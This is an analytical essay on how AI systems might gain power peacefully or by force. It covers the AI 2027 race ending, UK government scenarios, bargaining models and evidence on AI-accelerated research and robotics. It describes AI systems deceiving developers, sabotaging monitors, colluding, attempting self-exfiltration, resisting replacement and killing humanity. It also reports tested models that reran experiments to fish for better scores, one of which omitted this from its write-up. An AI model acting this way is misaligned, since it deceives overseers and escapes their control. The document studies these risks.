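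The AI systems earn money legally and become richer than people. Because they have many different goals, they keep markets, courts and some form of democracy to deal with one another. They probably don't get one vote each, since someone could create 100 million copies of an AI to win a close election. People are relatively poor and have little influence, but the same laws protect them and the AI systems.

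Humans would be in a position a little like that of Native Americans in the United States today. Conquest and mass killing came first in that case, but the comparison helps to show what might protect a weaker group. Some of the more powerful people may object to taking what the group has left, the group may be able to do enough damage to make the attempt not worth it, and other minorities may defend its rights for fear of being next. Whether AI systems would have moral objections depends on their goals, and people's ability to do damage would shrink as the systems grew stronger. The remaining protection, the fear of being next, works only if the AI systems are divided into many groups. If three to ten companies train all the leading models, and every copy of a model has the same values, there might be only a few large factions, which could make treaties with one another, as countries do,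 and leave people out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, thought something like this lawful arrangement had only about a 5% chance of working. People could prevent the situation by refusing to create more AI systems while humans were still stronger. But they wouldn't be sure which systems were misaligned, and each country would be tempted to use a few more to get ahead of its rivals.

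### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, is better than any human at that research. Company researchers find signs that it is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The story then splits into two endings. In the one where the race continues, events go like this:

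- **October 2027.** A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is inconclusive, and a Chinese company is two months behind.
- **November 2027.** Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's rules. China, frightened and losing, offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning.
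- **December 2027.** Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior politicians and military leaders. The economy is booming and people are optimistic.
- **2028.** Agent-5 reaches the public. Many people lose their jobs, but AI manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. The American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own government to build up arms. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans everything, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.
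- **2029.** The two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a single one, Consensus-1, which both believe will serve everyone. In fact it serves the goals of the two misaligned systems. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people receive a luxurious basic income.
- **2030.** The robot economy fills its zones and gets permission to expand into areas where people live. After about three months, Consensus-1 finds people too much of an obstacle. It releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone, and drones kill most of the survivors.

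In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point there is no robot army. Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it works through existing institutions and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. The president, Congress and the committee keep their formal powers but nearly always accept its advice. People who had warned about AI are mocked because none of the disasters they predicted has happened, and everyone else grows more confident with each week that passes without one.

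*AI 2027* says that none of this requires superhuman persuasion, and that the story would still work if Agent-5 lobbied only as well as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible for the politics, since Agent-5 mostly tells officials what they already want to hear. The story depends much more on secrecy, because Agent-5 has to sabotage the system that monitors it, and the two countries' AI systems have to conspire for more than a year, all without anyone finding proof. The takeover also only looks peaceful, since it involves deception from the beginning.

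### Two official futures

Governments have started to write such scenarios too, and theirs are less optimistic about the early years. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five futures to help officials test policies. It gives no probabilities and leaves out any policy response by the UK government, so Britain's inaction in these scenarios is not a finding.

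In GO-Science's "Transformation Economy" scenario, AI systems mostly do what their operators intend. From 2029 they can do most work that can be done remotely. People still approve high-level strategy but overrule the AI less and less. Unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of displaced workers find new work, and there are large protests, so few people think all is well. Robots are still uncommon outside industry. GO-Science expects that people would probably become increasingly disempowered in the 2030s even if the systems stayed secure. This scenario comes closest to a takeover without deception or misalignment, though it ends well before AI systems hold decisive power.

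"Take-Off" is closer to *AI 2027*. The leading American system has picked up hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incident looks isolated and the fixes seem to work. Competition with China makes officials reluctant to slow down, and the system gains significant control over critical infrastructure. Most people who still approve its decisions don't fully understand them. The main story ends in 2030, before any violence by the system. Looking ahead to 2040, GO-Science says that such systems could take extreme measures to keep or gain power, which in the worst case could threaten humanity's existence.

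Some futures look like an AI takeover but leave people in charge. In "Silicon Blackmail", one of the endings that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advanced AI*, three American companies make themselves indispensable. When the European Union tries to tighten its data rules, they threaten to withdraw their services, and the EU backs down. Elections continue, but politicians avoid laws that might provoke the companies. An ordinary voter might find this hard to tell apart from rule by AI, but the companies' executives could still change course.

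### What decides whether the peace lasts

Several of these stories are peaceful only while AI systems need people or have reason to fear them. In 2028 Agent-5 pays human workers very well to build its factories because it doesn't yet have enough robots, but by 2030 it no longer needs the workers. Critch's companies stop appeasing people once they can operate without human help. Once robots could run its power stations and make repairs, an AI system would have much less to lose by killing the people who did that work.

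Whether AI systems that no longer need people would kill them depends mostly on the systems' goals. In *AI 2027*, the systems give essentially no weight to what humans want, so they kill people for the land they occupy. Even slight concern for people might prevent this, since a civilisation spreading through the solar system would give up little by leaving them the Earth. Christiano's 2019 story has a weaker safeguard. Developers train AI systems to produce results that look acceptable on video, and killing people looks terrible. That protects people until a system can control what the cameras show, as happens in the 2021 story.

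The speed of economic growth also matters. The robot economy in *AI 2027* would double in about a year even without trading with people, and it runs out of room on Earth while still expanding. Slower growth would delay the conflict over land and give people longer to notice it coming. The number of independent AI factions could matter too, but it is hard to say whether more of them would make people safer. Rivalry between AI systems protects people in the lawful story, but in *AI 2027* the two rivals make a deal. People can also die without violence, as they do in the production web, if nobody with power has a reason to keep the air breathable.

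| Scenario | Date of events | Who gains power | Part played by robots | Deception? | Where people end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, first part | None given | Many AI systems chasing measurable targets | Small at first; a robot takeover may follow within about a year | Yes, as a way to hit targets | Richer for a while, then without influence |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | None given; roughly three years | Automated companies, regulators and armies | Build and run the factories; drones do the fighting | Yes, mainly at the end | Dead or totally disempowered |
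| Production web (Critch) | "Someday" | Automated companies | Replace nearly all workers | Not needed | Extinct through loss of farmland, water and air |
| Growing rich within the law | None given; a few years | Many AI systems with different goals | Automate the physical work | Possible, but not needed | Poorer and weaker, with legal rights |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2027–2030 | One misaligned AI, then a merger of two | Build an economy that no longer needs people | Yes, throughout | Nearly all killed in 2030 |
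| "Transformation Economy" (GO-Science) | 2029–2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Two US companies; AI makes more of the decisions | Mostly in industry | No | Losing influence; many unemployed |
| "Take-Off" (GO-Science) | 2029–2030, with an outlook to 2040 | A US public-private partnership on paper; increasingly its AI | Complex tasks in many industries | Yes | Approving decisions they don't understand; worse possible by 2040 |

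## Would AI systems that want power choose law over force?

AI systems that want power might take it by force or gain it lawfully. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 works through existing institutions until its successor can kill everyone, whereas the AI systems in the lawful scenario keep trading and obeying the courts. Matthew Barnett thinks acting lawfully would usually serve an AI's goals better, even if no human shares those goals.

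In July 2024, in the comments under Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Barnett argued that an AI that wants power might have good reasons to choose law over force. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It could fight humanity for the world's metal, or it could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. A war would destroy some of what the AI wanted and give everyone else a reason to fight back, including other AI systems whose plans it disrupted. If someone exposed the plot early, the AI could lose everything. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would unite against people, and thinks a future world war would more likely set one mixed coalition of humans and AI systems against another.

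Many people worried about AI assume that powerful agents with different values will try to take over. Barnett replies that people already live among billions of others who don't share their values, yet violent takeovers are rare. This is only partly reassuring, since no person or country today could easily defeat all the others.

The lawful route to power also mostly doesn't exist yet. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that AI systems are legally the property of the companies that make them. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defeating the other even though both would prefer peace. Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that legal rights would let misaligned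 systems negotiate openly instead of pretending to be aligned. Rights might do that, but an AI that planned to use force later would also behave well while it was weak, so people couldn't tell from its good behaviour whether it would stay peaceful.

### How easily could an AI win?

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, describes an AI choosing between its best plan for taking over and its best alternative. In this framework, the choice depends on how much the AI wants what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much it objects to what it would have to do, and how satisfied it would be without taking over.

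In a later essay, Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live under a false name in another country. Her wanting $10 million isn't enough to predict whether she will try, because that also depends on how much she likes her present life, fears prison and objects to stealing.

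Older arguments about AI risk didn't need most of this because they assumed that a superintelligence would win very easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the AI needn't worry about failure. If it has many routes to power, its objections to particular methods also matter less, because an AI that won't lie or kill may find a route that technically involves neither. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith takes an example from Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. The takeover would look much less attractive if attempting it carried even a 1% chance of someone destroying the paperclip.

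Barnett's argument fits into this framework, as the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the same discussion. It amounts to a claim that the best lawful option would be very good. So Barnett and Carlsmith don't disagree much about how an AI would choose. Its choice would depend on how good that option was compared with an easy victory.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, shows what would have to be true for force to pay. Let total control of the world's resources be worth 1 to an AI and having nothing be worth 0. Force pays when

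p(1 − d) − (1 − p)L > s

where p is the chance that force succeeds, d is the fraction of resources that the fighting destroys, L is the loss if force fails, and s is the share the AI could get lawfully. With d = 0.1 and L = 0.5, the AI needs the following lawful shares to prefer peace:

| Chance that force succeeds | Lawful share at which force stops paying | Most that is left for everyone else |
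|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 66% |
| 80% | 62% | 38% |
| 95% | 83% | 17% |

An AI with less than about a 36% chance of winning by force doesn't gain by trying, even if it would otherwise get nothing. Above that, each extra percentage point raises the share of the world's wealth it needs in order to prefer peace by 1.4 points. Peace therefore becomes less stable as AI grows stronger, unless its lawful share grows too. But if that share grows enough to keep the peace, people will have lost most of the world's wealth anyway, and a peaceful takeover will be well under way.

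Barnett expects the share to grow. An AI capable enough to win a war easily would probably also be capable enough to get very rich, so it would gain less from war. This is plausible if the law lets AI systems keep what they earn, but it wouldn't hold if they remained property.

The table also depends on assumptions about what AI systems want. An AI with modest goals might value 10% of the world's resources almost as much as all of them, and would then have little reason to fight. If ten systems had to split the world equally after a war, each would get a tenth at most. At a 95% chance of success, force would then be the better choice only for systems that expected to get less than about 6% of the world's resources lawfully. The inequality also leaves out any objection the systems might have to violence, which would make peace more attractive.

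### Why a good deal might still fail

If two sides agree on who would probably win a war, some peaceful split should suit them both better than fighting, because war destroys things they could have shared. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein takes this idea from the political scientist James Fearon and explains why human and AI negotiators might fail to reach such a deal.

AI systems and people might disagree about who would win a war. AI abilities are hard to measure, and a test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning. Suppose an AI puts its chance at 95% and people put it at 30%. The AI wants at least 83% of the prize. People expect to win 70% of the time and keep nine-tenths of the prize, so fighting is worth 63% to them. Together these demands exceed 100%, so no split can satisfy both sides.

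Promises are also hard to trust when one side keeps getting stronger. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 60% today and will be 95% in two years. If people fight now, they can expect 36% of everything, assuming defeat costs them nothing extra. If they wait, the AI can demand at least 83%, leaving them 17% or less. People might therefore attack first, and the AI might expect this and attack before they do. The AI could promise to settle for less later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a rival before it became more dangerous. An AI could also have a reason to act quickly if its developers were about to replace it with a newer model.

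The result changes if defeat would be terrible for people, because fear of losing a war can lead them to accept a peaceful takeover. If defeat carried the same extra loss of 0.5 for them as for the AI, fighting now would be worth only 6% to them, so they might sensibly accept 17% later.

People might not get even 17%. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and an AI that doesn't care about them. If the AI is a strong enough bargainer, it can push people below the model's baseline even if it depends on them completely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that peace is stable only if the AI strictly prefers it. If the AI is indifferent between peace and conflict, people have a reason to shut it down, and conflict follows.

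### Would human property survive?

If the peace holds and AI systems come to own most things, people would live on their investments, pensions and land, and would need those much stronger systems to respect their ownership.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have selfish reasons to respect human property. The other 49 American states could take roughly $1 trillion in wealth from Alaskans by amending the constitution or winning a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. On this view, "nobody takes anybody's property" is a focal point, an obvious rule that people can settle on without trusting or liking one another. If AI systems took everything from humans, each system would have to worry that it might be next. Older systems might worry most, since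 newer ones would soon be more capable than they are.

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs, according to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). The argument is still more careful than a simple appeal to the rule of law, because Assadi names other rules that AI systems might settle on:

- One AI far stronger than everyone else owns everything, and needs no rule at all.
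- Only systems with superhuman skill at coordinating have property rights.
- All AI systems have property rights, and humans have none.

Assadi gives only a 5–10% chance that AI research will speed itself up explosively without more chips. The essay also argues that better organisation need not lead to force, since Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't rob him. However, both are subject to a government that would punish Amazon for robbing him, and the man can vote in its elections.

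The last rule is the most worrying, because people have often lived by something like it. American settlers took the Cherokees' land while keeping secure property rights among themselves. Assadi argues that this harmed the settlers, since it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened later wars, but it didn't wreck the American economy. Assadi also concedes that the colonists who destroyed Tasmanian society may have gained by it. AI systems would find it harder to treat humans as a separate group if the two were thoroughly mixed in companies and families, so Assadi expects a slow transition to be safer.

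Competition between AI systems could also protect people. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned AI chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them. Rivals limit the theft because people can move away from an AI that takes too much. If people produce less, there is less to steal, but rivals would also have less reason to attract them.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) is gloomier in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, though he worries more about powerful people than about AI systems. He explores an unlikely but catastrophic case in which elites no longer need other people, and thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

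In the same discussion of Carlsmith's framework, Erich Grunewald pointed to the Neanderthals, who died out largely because of human activity even though they could fight back, fighting was dangerous, and no single human was in charge. Barnett replied that this shows only that a weaker population sometimes disappears, not that it does so by default. That is a fair answer to anyone who considers disaster inevitable, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to take the risk.

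Property rights could also fail to protect AI systems. If AI systems owned 95% of all capital but couldn't vote, human voters would be tempted to tax most of it away. AI systems that expected this might want votes or an army to protect their property.

### Buying the land that feeds people

AI systems might obey every property law and still leave people without food. A farmer who earns $500 a year from an acre of wheat might accept an AI company's offer of $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. If thousands of farmers do the same, food becomes scarce, and people who own no land or shares may be unable to afford it. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants legally exported grain while people starved.

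Defenders of a lawful transfer reply that such a rich economy could easily feed everyone. People could live on dividends, state pensions, help from relatives, or jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare. This is probably right as long as growth leaves some land free and governments are willing to pay. But people can grow richer and still afford less land, as the earlier income example showed, so a pension that rises with average prices might not protect them.

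Kokotajlo put a more extreme version to Barnett, in which AI systems persuade politicians to legalise heat pollution, fill the ocean floor with self-copying factories, and boil the oceans. His first version involved bribery, and Barnett called it violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying and asked why heat should count as violence if coal companies' pollution doesn't. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett says that a transfer in which AI systems overheated the atmosphere and killed everyone wouldn't be peaceful. This makes his position clear, but the factories in Kokotajlo's lobbying version would still be legal.

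Governments could protect people by reserving enough farmland and water for them and capping waste heat. Such laws would cost AI companies little if legislators passed them early. They would be harder to pass later, and AI owners might be able to repeal them. Cotton-Barratt worries that AI systems could decide humans use too many resources, reduce human rights by legitimate means, and then cut human numbers until a small population is left in something like a nature reserve.

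### Institutions for keeping the peace

Goldstein's proposals are meant to make peace attractive to AI systems, whatever their goals. They apply to AI with roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger system would have little reason to bargain.

To reduce disagreement about who would win, he suggests better tests of military ability, research into how AI systems reach decisions, and war games. He would also cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit how much AI systems can improve other AI systems. These limits address the problem in the table most directly, because they stop the chance of winning from rising faster than people can renegotiate.

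He also wants to give AI systems something to lose by granting them property and contract rights, which would let them profit from trade. Salib and Goldstein explain why small deals could succeed where a broad peace treaty would fail. If one side broke the treaty by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue. If AI systems had contract rights, though, courts could enforce a deal that exchanged computing power for a cancer cure, and each such deal would leave both sides a little richer. But an AI could also spend its earnings on becoming strong enough to win a war, and might then no longer need human customers.

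Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. Wars between countries often stay limited because both sides have borders and cities to protect, but AI systems may run in data centres inside human cities. A separate territory would give both sides a clear border to respect. It might also help AI systems organise, which would work against his suggestion to build many different kinds of AI so that they find it hard to act together.

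Finally, he proposes bringing AI systems into democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other, but that finding comes only from human democracies. AI citizens who could copy themselves might soon outnumber human voters and take control of the government without breaking any law.

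## What do the scenarios assume about timing, robots and governments?

A peaceful takeover requires AI that can replace people across most work, robots that can keep the physical economy running, and governments that allow both. The scenarios mostly assume all three and differ over how quickly they arrive. Any one of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others hold. For example, if robots turn out to be much harder to build than software, AI systems could do all office work and still need people to repair power lines.

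### Why most work would have to go

Losing a few professions to AI wouldn't disempower people. If AI wrote all the software and kept all the accounts, electricians, nurses and lorry drivers could still bring a country to a halt by going on strike. So which jobs people keep may matter more than how many. If machines did 95% of the work but only people could repair the power grid, a few thousand engineers would have enormous bargaining power, though they might use it mainly for themselves. People could still lose some influence before AI could do these essential jobs, because governments would depend less on taxing workers as wages shrank.

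AI can't yet replace the whole staff of an office. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Newer versions of both still fell short of the standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). People would still have to find the errors in the models' work, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models could replace two-thirds of the staff. These tests cover only one small research organisation, though, and plenty of office work is more routine.

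### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that builds more capable AI systems. It affects timing because the gains can compound. Suppose that, at the ordinary pace of research, it would take ten years to get from today's models to ones that could do nearly all office work. If AI doubles that pace and it then stays constant, the same progress would take five years. If the pace starts at double and doubles again after each quarter of the progress, it would take about two years and four months.

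Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's securities filing in October put the share for September above 90%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

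Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share alongside how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as leading a piece of research, so the rise from under 1% is probably more informative than the 26% figure itself.

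Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the best model made it run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 the best one made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. These results don't establish superhuman judgement, because the test used only moments when the researcher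 had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has independently checked some of this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

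The estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. At 1.1, recursive self-improvement would have barely begun. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so nobody else can check the reasoning.

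A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much one generation of models can add. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an existing AI model to a new use. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a small pilot, and AI does best on tasks with a clear score, like this one.

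### Can AI have the ideas too?

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

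GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A laboratory that relied on such researchers would need people to check all their claims.

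Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 started to build it and stopped after some experiments had poor results. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks where anyone can verify success. In its two case studies, agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected the research in both cases.

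These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up research by running experiments while people decide which ones to run. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from such incremental work, with big new ideas arriving years apart. The work that people still do then limits the overall speed, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If people do a tenth of the work and AI makes the rest instantaneous, research goes only ten times faster. Anthropic already has a similar bottleneck, since its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Whether progress becomes explosive depends largely on whether AI can take over the work that people still do.

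### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts for several milestones. One is full coding automation, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

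| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Most likely year 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | About 3–5 years later than the group's earlier model gave |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
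| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The first big change moved the dates later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this largely to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

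Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because the length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of what full coding automation would require, from AI that could handle tasks taking a person three years to AI that could handle tasks taking one year.

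Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple calculation that shows how such forecasts work. Let U be the number of times faster AI makes software engineers, so that U − 1 is the gain over working without it. If the gain doubles every five months, then after t months

U = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/5)

where U₀ is the speed-up today. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026 and 20 at full coding automation. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only a year, to May 2029. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the date would be early 2030. Getting the growth rate wrong therefore matters more than misjudging how useful AI is today, and nobody knows whether the rate will hold.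 Lifland's own forecast in August had an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

The newest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), is much more confident about an early date. Published on 10 November, it reports that all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They interpret METR's estimates as meaning that AI has made AI progress 1.7 times faster, which puts this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Because progress also depends on compute, a speedup of this size would require researchers to become more than 1.7 times as productive.

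Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source, so their new confidence depends heavily on an estimate with a wide range and mostly secret evidence. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Other forecasters have been much more sceptical. Before this update, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

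It seems reasonable to take 2027 seriously as a possible date for automated AI research, but not to plan on it. The same group moved its dates by years in both directions within twelve months. Its forecasts also concern what AI will be able to do, not when it will be put to use. An AI that can do every office job in 2028 might not be doing most of them until much later, and it still couldn't do physical work such as mending a roof.

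### Robots that build and repair robots

As long as AI systems depend on people for physical work, people could take back control by refusing to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date by which misaligned AI could have automated enough of the economy to survive without human workers.

Robots that only drive lorries and stack shelves wouldn't reach that threshold. Robots and the machines that make them wear out, so robots would also have to run the mines, chip factories and repair shops. Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose that building a robot takes 100 hours of human labour, and machines take over 95 of them. The same workforce can then build 20 times as many robots, but no more, because each one still needs five hours of human labour. Twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, which is far too few.

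Very few general-purpose robots exist. Manufacturers shipped between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, many of them for research and demonstrations. The ones in factories mostly did simple jobs such as moving boxes and loading parts. Factories had over four million industrial robots by then, but most were fixed arms that repeated the same few movements. Even if manufacturers built several times as many humanoids in 2026, the total would be roughly 100,000.

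The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If the number of robots doubles at a steady rate, the time needed to match them is

T = d × log₂(W/R)

where d is the doubling time, W is the number of robots needed and R is the number today. With 100,000 robots, W/R is 36,000, or about 15 doublings. Fewer robots might be enough. If only half of all jobs are physical, and a robot works three times as many hours as a person, 600 million would do, which takes between 12 and 13 doublings.

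| Doubling time | Years to 3.6 billion robots | Years to 600 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 year | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| 2 years | 30.3 | 25.1 |

The wait depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting number of robots. Starting with a million capable robots today instead of 100,000 would shorten the wait by only 3.3 doublings, and needing one-sixth as many in the end would shorten it by even less. Nobody has measured the doubling time for robots that build one another, because robots can't do that yet.

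By these standards *AI 2027* is very fast. To get from 2025 levels to the scenario's million robots a month by the end of 2028, production would have to double roughly every four months for more than three years. Raw materials wouldn't rule this out. At 70 kilograms each, 3.6 billion robots would weigh about 250 million tonnes, less than two years of the world's car production. Motors, gears, batteries and chips are more likely to cause delays, and so is getting robots to do a plumber's job in an unfamiliar house. Superhuman engineers might solve these problems quickly. Anthropic thinks that robotics might follow soon after recursive self-improvement, but offers no evidence for this beyond the general pattern of AI progress.

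Steady doubling would also make the change feel sudden. With a doubling time of one year, robots would amount to less than 3% of the human workforce after ten years. Five years later they would nearly match it, with most of that growth coming in the last three years. A government that waited until robots were doing an eighth of the world's work would have about three years left to act, which is shorter than many parliamentary terms.

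### What governments would have to let happen

Even if AI and robots became this capable, people would still have to let them take over. The scenarios mostly need four political conditions:

- **Costly restraint.** Companies and countries that hold back lose money or security to those that don't.
- **Voluntary adoption.** People hand work to AI because it helps them, so nobody has to force them.
- **Late regulation.** Officials act after people have come to depend on the systems.
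- **No effective veto.** Voters, courts and unions may object, but they can't stop the process at a price they are willing to pay.

The condition that a country loses out by holding back probably matters most, because it can weaken a veto that would otherwise work. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting up an expensive nuclear power station that was ready to run, and it never opened. Austria could do without the plant because it had rivers for hydropower and neighbours who would sell it electricity. A country that banned AI from its companies might have no such alternative, especially if it feared its neighbours' armies. If the leading countries agreed to hold back together, each would lose much less by doing so, and the other conditions might not be enough for a takeover.

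If adoption is voluntary, people can refuse. They might adopt AI eagerly at work but reject it in courts, schools or the police. The scenarios depend on AI spreading to the institutions that hold power, and adoption elsewhere doesn't guarantee that.

### Would people push back?

Jedlička, whose August 2026 critique was discussed earlier, thinks the gradual scenarios treat technology as something that happens to society, when people's reactions to what they expect also change what happens. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superhuman AI might provoke strikes, new political parties or bans before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development.

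The critique borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who argued that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička applies this to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which harms build up slowly and society, like a frog in warming water, doesn't react. Human societies constantly discuss whether things are getting worse. They have experts who disagree, newspapers that exaggerate and politicians who gain from taking sides, so it is odd to assume that nobody would notice or object.

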